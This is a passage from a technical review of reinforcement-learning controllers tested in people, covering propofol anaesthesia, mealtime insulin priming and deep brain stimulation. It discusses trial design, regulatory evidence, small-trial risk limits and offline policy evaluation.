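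The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it also proposed changing the device rules so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Companies therefore need to check the amended texts before planning around the original date.

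### Whether the rules ask for too much or too little

People who think these rules delay useful devices can point to the UVA/Padova simulator. If simulation cut several years of work to six months, patients whose diseases have no accepted simulator may be waiting years for tests that add little. Animal tests may also poorly predict how a controller will handle varied human patients. And because the FDA gives no specific advice on machine learning in closed-loop devices, a small company can take months to find out what evidence it needs. Meanwhile, patients continue with treatments that are less effective or take many clinic visits to adjust.

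The evidence for this view is limited. The six-month figure comes from the university that developed the simulator, and it measures the time to reach a human trial, not the market. The saving also depended on first building a simulator and checking it against human data. DBS researchers must still do that work, even though the FDA once accepted a model of diabetes.

Regulators and researchers may also trust simulated evidence too readily. Parvinian and colleagues found no clear link between how researchers used their patient models and how thoroughly they had checked them. Many took an existing model, changed it and relied on the earlier validation without testing the new version. In most studies that used a model for design, researchers examined whether they could build a controller with that model, but not whether doing so was a good idea. The review covered published research, though,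 and companies may give the FDA more evidence than they publish.

The procedure also lets the developer frame the question, rate the risk and propose the pass mark, so a company could make its model look adequate by asking an easy question. FDA reviewers can reject the argument, but they may not notice a mechanism that everyone has left out. The accepted diabetes simulator lacked daily rhythms for years, although its developers stated this openly.

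The seriousness of these concerns depends on what the simulation is meant to justify. In 2008 it supported a clinical trial, where researchers could discover the model's mistakes under supervision. Selling a device on simulated evidence alone would remove that check. In the webinar, FDA reviewer Finn Donaldson said this was possible in theory for a device in the highest risk class, but would be very hard in practice. That caution is reasonable for a learned brain stimulator, because its models still lack speech, mood and much of the mechanism of DBS. The case for relaxing the rules is stronger for short, supervised trials that stay within settings the patient has already tolerated, because a modelling error is less likely to cause lasting harm there and the trial supplies the human data that the model lacks.

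## First tests in people: propofol and insulin

Learned controllers for propofol and for insulin have both been tested in people. The propofol controller set every dose itself, and its developers began with healthy volunteers in an operating room. At the University of Virginia, the learned program only adds a dose of insulin at meals to a system that already worked without it, so researchers could begin with people who have type 1 diabetes. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (2025) cites a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in type 2 diabetes that preceded the Virginia trial, and *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites a randomised trial of learning-based mealtime dosing in the same disease.

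### The propofol controller and its pilot sessions

The controller that Moore and colleagues tested in an operating room at Stanford used the error, meaning the smoothed BIS minus its target, and the change in that error over the last 15 seconds. The change showed whether a patient who was too lightly anaesthetised was getting deeper or waking up. Every five seconds the controller chose one of 15 infusion rates, from zero to 6 millilitres a minute. At the concentration used, each decision could deliver at most 5 milligrams of propofol.

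The researchers trained the policy on one standard virtual patient whose $k_{e0}$ varied by up to 25%. They used a version of Q-learning called Q(λ), which corrects the values of earlier actions as well as the latest one. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between the new and old estimates at step $t$, the action taken $k$ steps earlier also gets a share of the correction:

$$Q(s_{t-k},a_{t-k}) \leftarrow Q(s_{t-k},a_{t-k}) + \alpha\,(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_t$$

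With $\gamma = 0.69$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, a dose given 15 seconds earlier receives 17% of the correction that the latest dose does, and a dose given a minute earlier receives almost nothing. Correcting earlier doses as well speeds up learning, but the corrections cover only a small part of the two and a half minutes that propofol takes to act. The controller had to learn about the delay indirectly, from how the error was changing.

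In the pilot sessions, heavy smoothing of the noisy BIS readings had added to the drug's own delay and made the control oscillate. To fix this, Moore and colleagues smoothed less and described the patient more coarsely. Instead of an exact error, the controller received three numbers between 0 and 1 for how well the reading fitted three fuzzy sets, "below target", "near target" and "above target". These sets overlap, so a reading slightly above the target can count as mostly near and partly above, and a random jump of a point or two changes the numbers only a little. Three more numbers described the change in the error in the same way. The researchers then divided each of the six numbers into ten bands, which gives a million possible states, and stored a value for every combination of state and infusion rate. A jump too small to move any number into another band has no effect on the dose.

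This reduced the oscillation enough for the study to go ahead. The researchers had not surveyed other ways of filtering the signal, and they note that clinical trials are expensive and hard to interrupt once begun. Changing the inputs also means learning a new table of values, which was practical here because the training patient was simulated.

### A simulated examination with pass marks

Before the main study, the researchers tested the finished policy on 1,000 simulated patients of different ages, sizes and sensitivities to propofol. Each patient spent four hours under anaesthesia, while the target BIS moved between 40, 50 and 60. Random disturbances imitated surgery. Four in five raised the BIS, and the rest lowered it.

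The researchers took their pass marks from three published studies of other controllers and tried to set them somewhat higher than those controllers had managed. They admit that no study links these measures to better outcomes for patients, so a pass meant only good control of the BIS. The policy passed on every measure, but Moore and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because nobody had verified their model of how patients vary. The study's lead clinician reviewed the results and approved the move to volunteers. This meant judging whether the model was good enough for that decision, years before V&V 40 set out a procedure for doing so.

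*Reinforcement Learning Versus Proportional-Integral-Derivative Control of Hypnosis in a Simulated Intraoperative Patient* (Moore, Quasny and Doufas, 2011) compared a related method with PID, the standard engineering controller, testing each on 1,000 simulated patients. The learned policy kept the BIS within five points of the target 80% of the time, against 57% for PID, which tended to leave patients too deeply anaesthetised. The learned policy took longer to bring on anaesthesia but overshot less. The typical error in the worst-controlled patient was also about half as large under the learned policy as under PID.

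This is good evidence that the learned policy suits the simulated patient, but weaker evidence about real patients, in whom PID and related controllers had been used long before. A simple controller of this type gave satisfactory anaesthesia to 100 surgical patients in a 1999 study that Moore and colleagues cite, although another PID controller oscillated around its target in some later patients. The volunteer study did not include PID.

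### Fifteen healthy volunteers

The 15 volunteers were 11 men and 4 women with an average age of 21. They had fasted for at least six hours, and staff monitored their vital signs to the usual standards for anaesthesia. An anaesthetist switched the controller on with a BIS target of 40 or 60, chosen at random. Once the volunteer had settled, the controller ran undisturbed for 15 minutes. The team applied an electrical stimulus to the thigh to simulate surgery and ran the controller for another 15 minutes. They then repeated the procedure at the other target.

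Safety depended mainly on the people in the room. Moore and colleagues noted that the controller couldn't reliably manage a long loss of the BIS signal and should be only one part of a more robust device. They also kept the policy fixed during treatment. Continued learning was practical, but they expected it to be easier to convince an ethics board, and later a regulator, that a fixed policy was safe.

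In the table, the simulated figures are medians. The volunteers' errors are averages, and errors are percentages of the target.

| Measure | Pass mark | Simulated patients | Volunteers, target 60 | Volunteers, target 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of error | at most 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Variation in error within a person | at most 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Time within 5 BIS points, from the paper's summary | at least 80% | 82.4% | 92.8% | 79.0% |
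| Same measure, median of the individual results | at least 80% | not applicable | 89.1% | 67.2% |

The controller did about as well in the volunteers as in the simulated patients at a target of 60, but clearly worse at 40. Part of the difference in the first two rows arises because error is measured as a percentage of the target, and four BIS points is 10% of 40 but less than 7% of 60. However, the time within five points of the target, which doesn't have this bias, also fell.

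Moore and colleagues attribute this to the way the drug's effect varies with dose. In a deeply anaesthetised person, extra propofol changes the BIS very little, so the controller has to give a lot to produce any response. When it stops the pump, propofol stored in other tissues keeps flowing back into the blood. The controller could not allow for this because its inputs described only the distance from the target. A reading five points above the target gave the same input whether the BIS was 45 or 65, although the right dose was different. The researchers suggest adding the BIS itself to the inputs.

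The last two rows of the table disagree because the paper's summary does not match its individual results. The summary's averages for the size and variation of the error are identical to those in the 2010 report of the same experiment by Moore and colleagues, so the individual results may come from a later analysis that the summary doesn't include. According to the summary, the controller passed overall and narrowly failed at the target of 40. But in the individual results, only 4 of the 15 volunteers were within five points of the target for at least 80% of the time when both targets are pooled. When the targets are scored separately, 10 volunteers reached that mark at 60 and 2 did at 40.

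The worst result came from a volunteer who coughed hard at the target of 40 and whose BIS stayed within five points of it for only 28% of the time. In an interview after the session, the volunteer mentioned having a cold. There will be many such surprises with surgical patients. The electrical stimulus visibly roused five volunteers at 40 and eight at 60, and each time the controller brought the BIS back towards its target. The stimulus was a somewhat unfair test, because propofol doesn't relieve pain and a surgical patient would normally receive an opioid as well.

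The study shows that a policy trained entirely on a simulated patient can hold healthy young adults near a chosen depth of anaesthesia for about an hour, even when their response to the drug differs from the model's. It can't show that the policy does this better than an anaesthetist or a PID controller, because neither controlled any volunteer's dose. Moore and colleagues instead compared their results with published figures from other studies, many of which involved surgery.

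### Learned anaesthesia control since then

Moore and colleagues named surgical patients as the obvious next step, but most later research on RL for anaesthesia returned to simulation. In 2022, MIT News described a propofol policy based on neural networks that outperformed more traditional software on simulated patients. The researchers also gave it records of real operations, and its proposed doses closely matched those of the anaesthetists. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show how a patient would have responded to the policy's dose where it differed from the anaesthetist's. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three more RL controllers from 2023 to 2025, all tested in simulation.

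In *Multi-Agent Learning for Precise and Collaborative Control* (2026), the controller reportedly used about half the total dose that human experts did. The experiments relied on a simulator, which determined whether half the dose was enough. If the simulator underestimates how much anaesthetic a patient needs during a painful part of an operation, a policy that gives too little will look efficient.

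Trials in patients have begun, mostly in China. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a plan to randomly assign 164 people to receive ciprofol, a newer relative of propofol, from either a learned controller or an experienced anaesthetist. The company running the trial chose an easy setting, with procedures of less than an hour and no patients with obesity, sleep apnoea or heart, liver or kidney disease. According to BiotechHunter's listing of the same title, the trial has five sites and was due to finish in October 2025. No results appear to have been published.

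The trial's stated hypothesis is that anaesthesia by professionals is "not inferior" to anaesthesia by the AI model. This is backwards, because professionals are the established treatment and the trial should test whether the model is not inferior to them. The wording may be only a slip in the registry entry, but confirming the hypothesis as written would not show whether the controller is good enough to use.

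*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 8,532 registered studies, describes a similar randomised trial in which a learned controller sets the dose of ciprofol during surgical abortion without a doctor's moment-to-moment involvement. The survey describes RL as a method that continuously updates its policy as the patient responds. Some RL controllers, including the one at Stanford, have a fixed policy, so it is unclear from this description whether the policy in this trial changes during an operation.

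A hospital in Beijing has planned a more cautious study. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia*, an RL program suggests doses of propofol and the opioid remifentanil, and the anaesthetist decides whether to follow them. The study is to include 40 patients having elective operations, and the main measure is the share of time with a BIS between 40 and 60. This arrangement protects patients from a bad policy as long as the anaesthetist recognises bad advice, but it also makes the policy harder to evaluate, because good results may be due to the anaesthetist ignoring some of its suggestions.

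Learned controllers also have to compete with existing automatic systems, which can outperform manual dosing. APSF's *Closed Loop Systems for Automated Hypnotic Drug Delivery During General Anaesthesia* summarises a pooled analysis of trials in which BIS-guided closed-loop systems increased the time in the target range by 17.6% over standard care. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and had their breathing tubes out sooner, with no difference in the amount of propofol used. A learned controller that outperforms an anaesthetist may therefore offer no advantage over existing automatic systems. Trials that compare the two kinds of controller directly would be more useful than more trials against manual dosing.

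### A learned dose at mealtimes

Most automated insulin systems need users to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrate content. Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so a controller that waits for glucose to rise will dose late. The Virginia group's system, AIDANET, is meant to work without announcements. According to UVA Health, it looks for a pattern in the glucose readings that suggests a meal, gives a "priming" dose at once, and then adds insulin as needed. The program runs on a phone that communicates with a glucose sensor and an insulin pump.

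The program gives the priming dose when it infers from rising glucose that the person is eating. This gets insulin working sooner, but if something other than a meal caused the rise, the person has received insulin with no food to match, and the pump can't remove it.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes an earlier pilot in which six adults with type 1 diabetes used a version of AIDANET at home for a week. With no meal announcements, their glucose was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre 67.7% of the time. This version replaced the original control algorithm with a small neural network that reproduced its doses almost exactly. The network made the program compact enough for small devices without introducing a new dosing strategy.

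The newer trial adds RL to the priming step. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2024), the existing priming program uses only the last 30 minutes of data, while the RL-trained one uses glucose and insulin levels from the past three days to identify patterns. Someone who always eats a large breakfast could get a larger priming dose in the morning. A fixed policy could make this adjustment because its input, the three-day record, changes over time.

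According to UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025), a computer simulation by postdoctoral researcher Ali Tavasoli helped win the FDA's agreement to the trial. The announcement calls this "FDA approval", but the agreement covers only the trial, not the sale of the system, which remains experimental.

The plan was for 16 adults to take part for about three weeks:

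- **At home on the standard system.** Participants use AIDANET for a week. This gives the researchers a baseline and sets up the control algorithm for each person.
- **Under supervision.** Participants stay at a hotel and use each version for 18 hours. Half of them start with the standard version and half with the new one.
- **At home on the new system.** Participants use the RL version for a week while researchers monitor them remotely.

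The main measure is the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 during the hotel sessions. Each session runs from six in the evening until noon the next day, so it covers dinner, breakfast and the night between them, when a sleeping person may not notice falling glucose.

*Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, requires participants to have used an automated insulin system within the last three months. They also need a companion who knows the emergency procedures for very low glucose and lives with them or within about half an hour of them. The trial excludes anyone who has had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year. These precautions are sensible, but they leave out the people for whom a wrong priming dose would be most dangerous.

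The trial was due to end in July 2025. Its registry entry, last updated that May, still lists it as recruiting. No results appear to have been published, so the effect of the learned priming dose is unknown.

### What the Virginia design can separate

An earlier trial tested priming doses without RL. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of The Postprandial Impact of Automated Priming Bolus* describes a four-night hotel stay in which people with type 1 diabetes used a fully automatic controller with and without priming, in random order, which isolates the effect of priming. The later trial keeps priming in both versions and changes how the program chooses the dose.

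But the later trial changes two things at once, because the new program was trained with RL and has far more data to work from. If it does better, the three-day history may be the reason. An ordinary rule based on someone's usual breakfast time might do as well. Separating the effects of RL and the extra data would require testing a third version, with three days of data and no RL.

The hotel sessions give the fairest comparison because the order is random and each person serves as their own control. The weeks at home are harder to interpret. According to the university's description, everyone uses the standard system first and the new one last, so participants may improve simply because they are more used to the equipment. An unusually active or stressful week could also distort either result. Participants know which version they are using, and they might eat more carefully with the one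 they trust less.

The group has since planned a larger trial. Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* gives a target of 50 adults and a period from April 2026 to April 2027. Participants are to spend four weeks on AIDANET AI, two on AIDANET and two on a hybrid system, which leaves mealtime doses partly to the user. Tundra Space describes the new element only as AI that learns meal patterns, so it is unclear whether this is the same RL program. Most of the 12 study visits are by telephone or online, according to UVA Health.

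Including a hybrid system makes this trial more useful for patients. If the automatic version keeps glucose in range only slightly less often than a system that needs meal announcements, many people might accept the difference to avoid counting carbohydrates.

### How the two groups limited the risk

| | Propofol | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 healthy volunteers | 16 adults with type 1 diabetes (planned) |
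| What the learned policy sets | Every dose | Priming doses at meals |
| Time on the learned policy | About an hour at steady depth | 18 hours, then a week at home |
| Who can step in | An anaesthetist in the room | Staff at the hotel, then remote monitors and a companion |
| Comparison | Published results from other studies | The same system with the older priming program |

Healthy volunteers are suitable for testing propofol controllers because the drug anaesthetises anyone, and a fit 20-year-old can tolerate a dosing error that might badly lower a frail patient's blood pressure. However, these tests provide little evidence about how a controller would perform in frail patients. Healthy volunteers are not suitable for testing insulin controllers, because their own pancreas adjusts to every meal and would interfere with the test.

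DBS trials also can't start with healthy people, because no ethics board would let surgeons implant a lead in a healthy brain for this purpose. The first participants have to be patients who already have a lead, so the Virginia approach, with short supervised sessions and a familiar treatment running in the background, is the more useful precedent.

If the learned part gives too small a priming dose, the existing controller, AIDANET, can add insulin later, but if the dose is too large, AIDANET can only reduce or stop the insulin that follows, and after that the participant has to eat something. An upper limit on the priming dose would protect against overdoses more reliably than AIDANET does. Excessive stimulation in DBS is easier to correct because a device can lower the amplitude within moments, although some effects take longer to fade.

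Supervision also affects what a trial can discover. The anaesthetist at Stanford noticed that volunteers had fallen asleep and woke them, which kept the experiment going and identified a fault in the model. Participants at home have no such observer, but they skip meals, drink alcohol and catch colds, which people rarely do during a hotel stay. Testing in a hotel first and then at home lets researchers catch the obvious errors while help is close and look for the unusual ones afterwards.

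### How much risk a small trial can rule out

Moore and colleagues do not report a count of adverse events. Suppose that none of their 15 volunteers had a serious one. If the true probability of a serious event is $p$ for each person, the probability of seeing none among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

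For 15 people this is 18.1%. If a controller seriously harmed almost one person in five, there would still be a 5% chance of no serious harm in a trial of this size.

| People treated with no serious event | Highest rate still compatible (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 15 (the propofol study) | 18.1% |
| 16 (the Virginia plan) | 17.1% |
| 50 (the planned follow-up) | 5.8% |
| 82 (half of the endoscopy trial) | 3.6% |
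| 299 | 1.0% |

The limit is roughly three divided by the number of participants, so halving it takes twice as many participants.

Some of the harms that matter most in anaesthesia are much rarer than 1%. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which 0.13% of surgical patients were aware of what was happening during their operation. At that rate, a group of 15 has about a 2% chance of including at least one case, and researchers would need about 2,300 patients for a 95% chance of seeing one. No first trial can do this, so the evidence has to come from larger trials and from monitoring after a device goes on sale.

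The length of treatment matters as well as the number of people. The volunteers spent about 15 hours in total at a steady depth of anaesthesia. If the risk is the same in every hour, the true rate could still be 0.2 events an hour after 15 hours without one, which would mean a 55% chance of at least one event during a four-hour operation. For the Virginia trial, 16 people at home for a week would provide 112 days of use. If nobody had a severe episode of low glucose in that time, the true rate could still be almost ten a year for each person.

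These limits apply only to future patients who resemble the participants. Tests on fifteen fit students cannot set a limit on the risk to an 80-year-old with heart disease, however long the sessions last. Even if the Virginia trial recorded no harm, that result would not apply to the people it excluded because of earlier episodes of severe low blood sugar.

Small trials are better for measuring outcomes that every participant experiences. Each participant in Virginia wears a sensor that records glucose day and night, so the researchers can compare the time spent below 70 with each version even if nobody has an emergency. Participants in the six-person AIDANET pilot spent 1.6% of the time below 70, or about 23 minutes a day. If the learned priming dose doubled that figure, a trial of 16 people might well detect the increase, which would be a reason to stop the trial before anyone lost consciousness.

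## Retraining between clinic visits

A patient who already has a DBS implant can supply the training data for a learned policy. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) describes policies that Gao, Feng and colleagues at Duke University trained on recordings from four people with Parkinson's disease and tested on the same people at monthly clinic visits. The training used no simulated brain circuit, whereas Gao and colleagues had trained and tested the group's earlier controller only on a computational model.

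This removes one source of model mismatch, but a clinic visit supplies a few hours of data at most.

### One round of learning a month

The Duke procedure repeats four steps:

1. At a visit, the team tests the current policies and records the brain signal, the stimulation and the patient's symptoms.
2. After the patient goes home, offline RL uses all of that patient's recordings so far to adjust the best policies or train new ones from scratch.
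3. Offline policy evaluation estimates from the recordings how well each new policy would perform, and the team ranks the candidates.
4. At the next visit, the team tests the most promising candidates, which also produces data for the next round.

The controller learns only between visits, so clinicians can assess each policy before it controls any stimulation. However, a mistaken estimate can go uncorrected for a month. Offline RL is prone to such mistakes because it may overestimate the benefit of an amplitude that the recordings rarely contain. Some offline methods lower their estimates for rare actions. Gao and colleagues considered one of these, conservative Q-learning, but chose an actor-critic method because such methods generally learn faster.

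On each day of testing, a patient tried two to four learned policies for 5 to 20 minutes at a time, with a session of constant stimulation between policies. The patients had a research version of a Medtronic implant, with electrodes in both the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus. Every two seconds, the implant sent its recordings to a tablet computer, which calculated beta strength, ran the policy and sent back a new amplitude.

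### What the policy measured and what it was rewarded for

The policy's input was the last ten readings of beta strength in the subthalamic nucleus, covering 20 seconds. An implant can measure beta strength, unlike the thalamic error index used in the earlier simulations. The output $a_t$ was a fraction of the patient's usual constant amplitude, from 0 (no stimulation) to 1 (the clinician's setting). The policy could therefore reduce the stimulation but never exceed a level the patient already tolerated.

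The first recordings came from a controller that chose amplitudes at random, above a minimum set to keep patients safe and comfortable. A follow-up study, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), gives this minimum as 40% of the maximum amplitude for one patient and 60% for the other three, and applies it to the learned policies as well. Once learned policies clearly outperformed the random controller, the team added sessions run by those policies to the training data.

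The reward at each step was

$$r_t = -\,[\beta_{t+1} \ge \xi] \;-\; 0.3\,a_t$$

The bracket equals 1 if the next beta reading is at or above the patient's threshold $\xi$ and 0 otherwise. Full stimulation therefore carries a penalty of 0.3, and a high beta reading carries a penalty of 1. If we ignore later effects, raising the amplitude from 60% to 100% adds 0.12 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a high reading by more than 12 percentage points.

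At the end of each session, the team collected three measures that mattered more directly to the patient. The patient opened and closed a hand as fast as possible for ten seconds while a motion sensor timed the movements, then rated the treatment from 1 to 10. A smartwatch worn during the session provided the share of time the patient had at least mild tremor. These scores came too rarely to guide training, so the team used them to evaluate finished policies.

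### Why old recordings are hard to reuse

Offline policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using recordings of sessions run under the old policy. The new policy would often have made different choices, and the recordings don't show what would have followed from them.

Importance sampling deals with this by giving more weight to the recorded sessions that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If $b$ is the old policy, $\pi$ the new one and $G_i$ the return in recorded session $i$, the estimate from $n$ sessions of $T$ steps is

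$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

With enough data, this gives the right answer without a model of the patient, but it is difficult to use because the weight is a product of one ratio per step.

Suppose the old policy chose between a high and a low amplitude with equal probability, and the new one chooses the high amplitude 55% of the time. Each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, close to 1. The table shows how the product of these ratios changes, and roughly how many sessions recorded under the new policy would be as informative as 100 old ones.

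| New policy's chance of choosing high | Session length | Typical weight | 100 old sessions are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 seconds (10 steps) | 0.95 | 91 sessions |
| 55% | 10 minutes (300 steps) | 0.22 | 5 sessions |
| 60% | 10 minutes (300 steps) | 0.002 | less than 1 session |

The weights still average 1 in theory, but in the last row that average depends on extremely rare sessions with enormous weights. A real set of recordings will probably contain no such sessions, or one that determines the whole estimate.

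The Duke policies are even harder to evaluate because they always choose the same amplitude for the same readings. If a policy would have chosen 72% and the recording contains 71%, the strict ratio is zero. The evaluator has to count close amplitudes as matches, and the result then depends on how close they must be.

One method reduces the problem by weighting each reward only by the choices made before it. Another, dual-DICE, avoids the long product by estimating how much more often the new policy would encounter each combination of readings and amplitude. But Gao, Schmidt and colleagues write in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Learning-based Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers* that corrections of this type can bias the estimate.

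### Simulated sessions from a learned patient model

The Duke group instead learns a model of the patient from the recordings and tests each candidate policy on that model. The model represents the patient's condition at each step as a set of hidden numbers, $z_t$, called a latent state. Nobody defines what these numbers mean; during training, one neural network infers them from the recorded beta readings and amplitudes, and others use them to reconstruct the session.

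Training looks for the networks that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid z_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_{t-1} \mid z_t) + \log p(r_{\text{end}} \mid z_T)\right] - D$$

The three terms in the bracket reward the model for reproducing the beta readings $s_t$, the step-by-step rewards and the end-of-session score $r_{\text{end}}$. The penalty $D$ grows when the latent states inferred from a recording differ from those the model would have predicted by itself. Without this penalty, the model could reconstruct old sessions well but fail to generate new ones.

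To simulate a session, the program draws a random starting latent state and converts it into beta readings. The candidate policy chooses an amplitude, the model draws the next latent state, and this repeats until the session ends. The model then predicts the final score. The policy's estimated value is the average total over many simulated sessions.

An earlier version of the model converted each predicted beta reading back into a latent state before the next step, so errors in the readings carried into later predictions. The version for patients predicts each latent state directly from the previous one. This removes one way for errors to accumulate, but the model is still unreliable for amplitudes that the recordings rarely contain, such as those below the minimum used in exploration.

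Gao and colleagues first tested the approach in 2022 on a computational model of the brain. They trained a latent model on 12,000 recorded steps and used it to rank 20 policies, and its rankings were more accurate than those from importance sampling. They also imitated the clinic schedule by making the simulated patient available for only one training episode in five. Choosing the next policy with the latent model led to better results than choosing it at random, especially in the second half of training. This is the most direct evidence that offline ranking speeds up learning, but it comes from simulation, and random choice is a weak baseline. Nobody has made the same comparison in patients.

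### How well the rankings matched the clinic

In the clinical study, Gao and colleagues ranked six policies for each patient and compared the rankings with results from real sessions. The latent model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling or dual-DICE did. Its top-rated policy also came closer to the return of the best policy than theirs did. All three methods had about the same error in predicting the size of the return.

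The follow-up study was stricter because the methods had to predict only the patient's outcome. This was a weighted score, half from the patient's rating and a quarter each from hand speed and tremor. The team measured each policy's true score over more than 100 minutes of clinic sessions, or over 40 hours for all 24 policies. Each patient had six policies, of which five were learned and one was constant stimulation at the lowest permitted amplitude.

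Gao and colleagues also tried a combined method. It first uses the latent model to spread each session's final score over its steps, giving similar values to steps with similar latent states. It then applies importance sampling to those values. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Patient D |
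|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Latent model alone | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Combined method | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The latent model alone ranked the policies better than importance sampling in three of the four patients, though only slightly in two of them, and its predicted scores were further from the true ones in all four. The combined method ranked the policies best in every patient. With only six policies, a correlation for one patient would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the consistency across patients is more persuasive than most of the individual correlations.

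For choosing what to test next, finding a good policy matters more than ranking all of them correctly. The latent model alone was good enough for this, since the policy it rated highest scored within 3% of the best one in every patient. This was partly because clinicians had screened the policies beforehand, so several of them performed almost equally well.

### Why the training reward could not do the ranking

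The follow-up study shows why it would be risky to use a simpler procedure and test whichever policy is expected to earn the most training reward. The table gives the patient outcome scores for the two policies with the highest training reward, and the best outcome score among all six policies.

| Patient | Highest training reward | Second-highest training reward | Best outcome of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
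| A | 182 | 105 | 187 |
| B | 229 | 186 | 240 |
| C | 164 | 69 | 166 |
| D | 155 | 66 | 155 |

Of the six policies, the one that ranked second on training reward had the worst outcome in all four patients. The team did not identify this policy in the published tables, but it may well have been the constant minimum setting, which they included as an example of poor control. Low amplitude increases the reward, so undertreatment can score well.

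Training reward and patient outcome were negatively correlated in every patient, from −0.28 to −0.60. The worst policy is the best explanation for the negative sign, because without it the correlation becomes positive in three of the four patients. The reward was therefore somewhat useful for comparing the learned policies with one another, but it did not reveal the one that left patients undertreated. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the negative sign to the reward consisting only of penalties. That can't be the reason, because adding a constant to every policy's total would make them all positive and leave the correlation unchanged. Predicting the end-of-session score offline gives the team a chance to notice a policy that undertreats patients before anyone tries it.

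### A smaller network for an implant

The policies used a neural network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and one output, so each decision takes about 124,000 multiplications. A tablet can do this easily, but an implant has a small processor and a battery that also has to power the stimulation.

Gao and colleagues therefore used policy distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. They ran the finished policy on the recorded beta readings, noted the amplitudes it chose, and trained a network with layers of 20 and 10 units to choose the same ones by minimising

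$$\sum_{s} \left(\pi_{\text{large}}(s) - \pi_{\text{small}}(s)\right)^2$$

The team added noisy copies of the readings so that the small network would also behave sensibly between the recorded examples. The network needs about 410 multiplications per decision, roughly 300 times fewer than the policy it imitates. Because a network that imitates well on average can still differ greatly in some rare situation, the team tested the distilled policies on patients separately.

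The average computing time on the tablet fell only from 4.8 to 3.0 milliseconds. The large network's times had a standard deviation of 32 milliseconds. A single delay of about 450 milliseconds among the 200 measurements could produce that much variation and explain the whole difference in the averages. Either network is fast enough for a decision every two seconds, so the saving matters mainly for a future implant that runs the policy itself, which the team left for later work.

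Distillation did not extend the battery life of the research system. The system ran for 227 minutes with the large network, 220 with the small one and 247 with a controller that chose amplitudes at random. Each run ended when the tablet or the implant fell to 10% charge. With either network, the system ran for less than four hours, which is enough for a clinic visit but not for a day at home.

### Less energy, but unproven equivalence

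The full and distilled policies controlled stimulation for a total of about 15 hours across the four patients. They used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than constant stimulation did, and the reduction was statistically significant in every patient.

This is a real result in people, but it does not show that adjusting the amplitude every two seconds was responsible. If energy rises with the square of amplitude, a constant setting at 89% of the usual amplitude would use 20% less energy, and one at 67% would use 55% less. The clinical study compared the policies with full constant stimulation and with no stimulation. It did not compare them with constant stimulation at each policy's average energy, a matched control like the one in the McGill slice experiments.

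The energy figure also covers only stimulation, not the power needed for sensing, computing and radio communication. The team did not report how long the system's batteries last with constant stimulation, so the overall saving is unknown.

To compare symptoms under the learned policies and constant stimulation, Gao and colleagues used beta strength, hand speed, tremor and patient rating. Most of these comparisons gave p-values of at least 0.05, and they concluded that the policies were "non-inferior". The test does not support this conclusion, because the p-value can be above 0.05 even when there is a real difference, if the study is too small or the measurements are too noisy to detect it.

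To establish non-inferiority, researchers first decide how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable. They then have to show that the plausible range for the true difference stays within that margin. Suppose that patients may lose at most one point on the ten-point rating. The following results are invented:

| Learned policy minus constant stimulation | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Non-inferior? |
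|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 points | −1.9 to +0.3 | above 0.05 | Not shown |
| −0.4 points | −0.7 to −0.1 | below 0.05 | Yes |

The difference in the first result is not significant, but the loss could still be almost two points. In the second, the learned policy is significantly worse, but the loss is small enough to accept. Testing only for a difference can therefore lead to accepting a policy that is too much worse or rejecting one that is good enough.

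Most measures were significantly worse in the sessions without stimulation, so the study could detect a large loss of benefit, and the learned policies did not generally cause one. A moderate loss could still have gone unnoticed. The order of the sessions may have favoured the learned policies, because each one after the first followed a period of constant stimulation, and any benefit that takes longer than 5 to 20 minutes to fade would have carried over. Two patients had tremor that returned within seconds at low amplitude, so carry-over is a smaller concern for tremor than for symptoms that return more slowly.

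### Results since 2023

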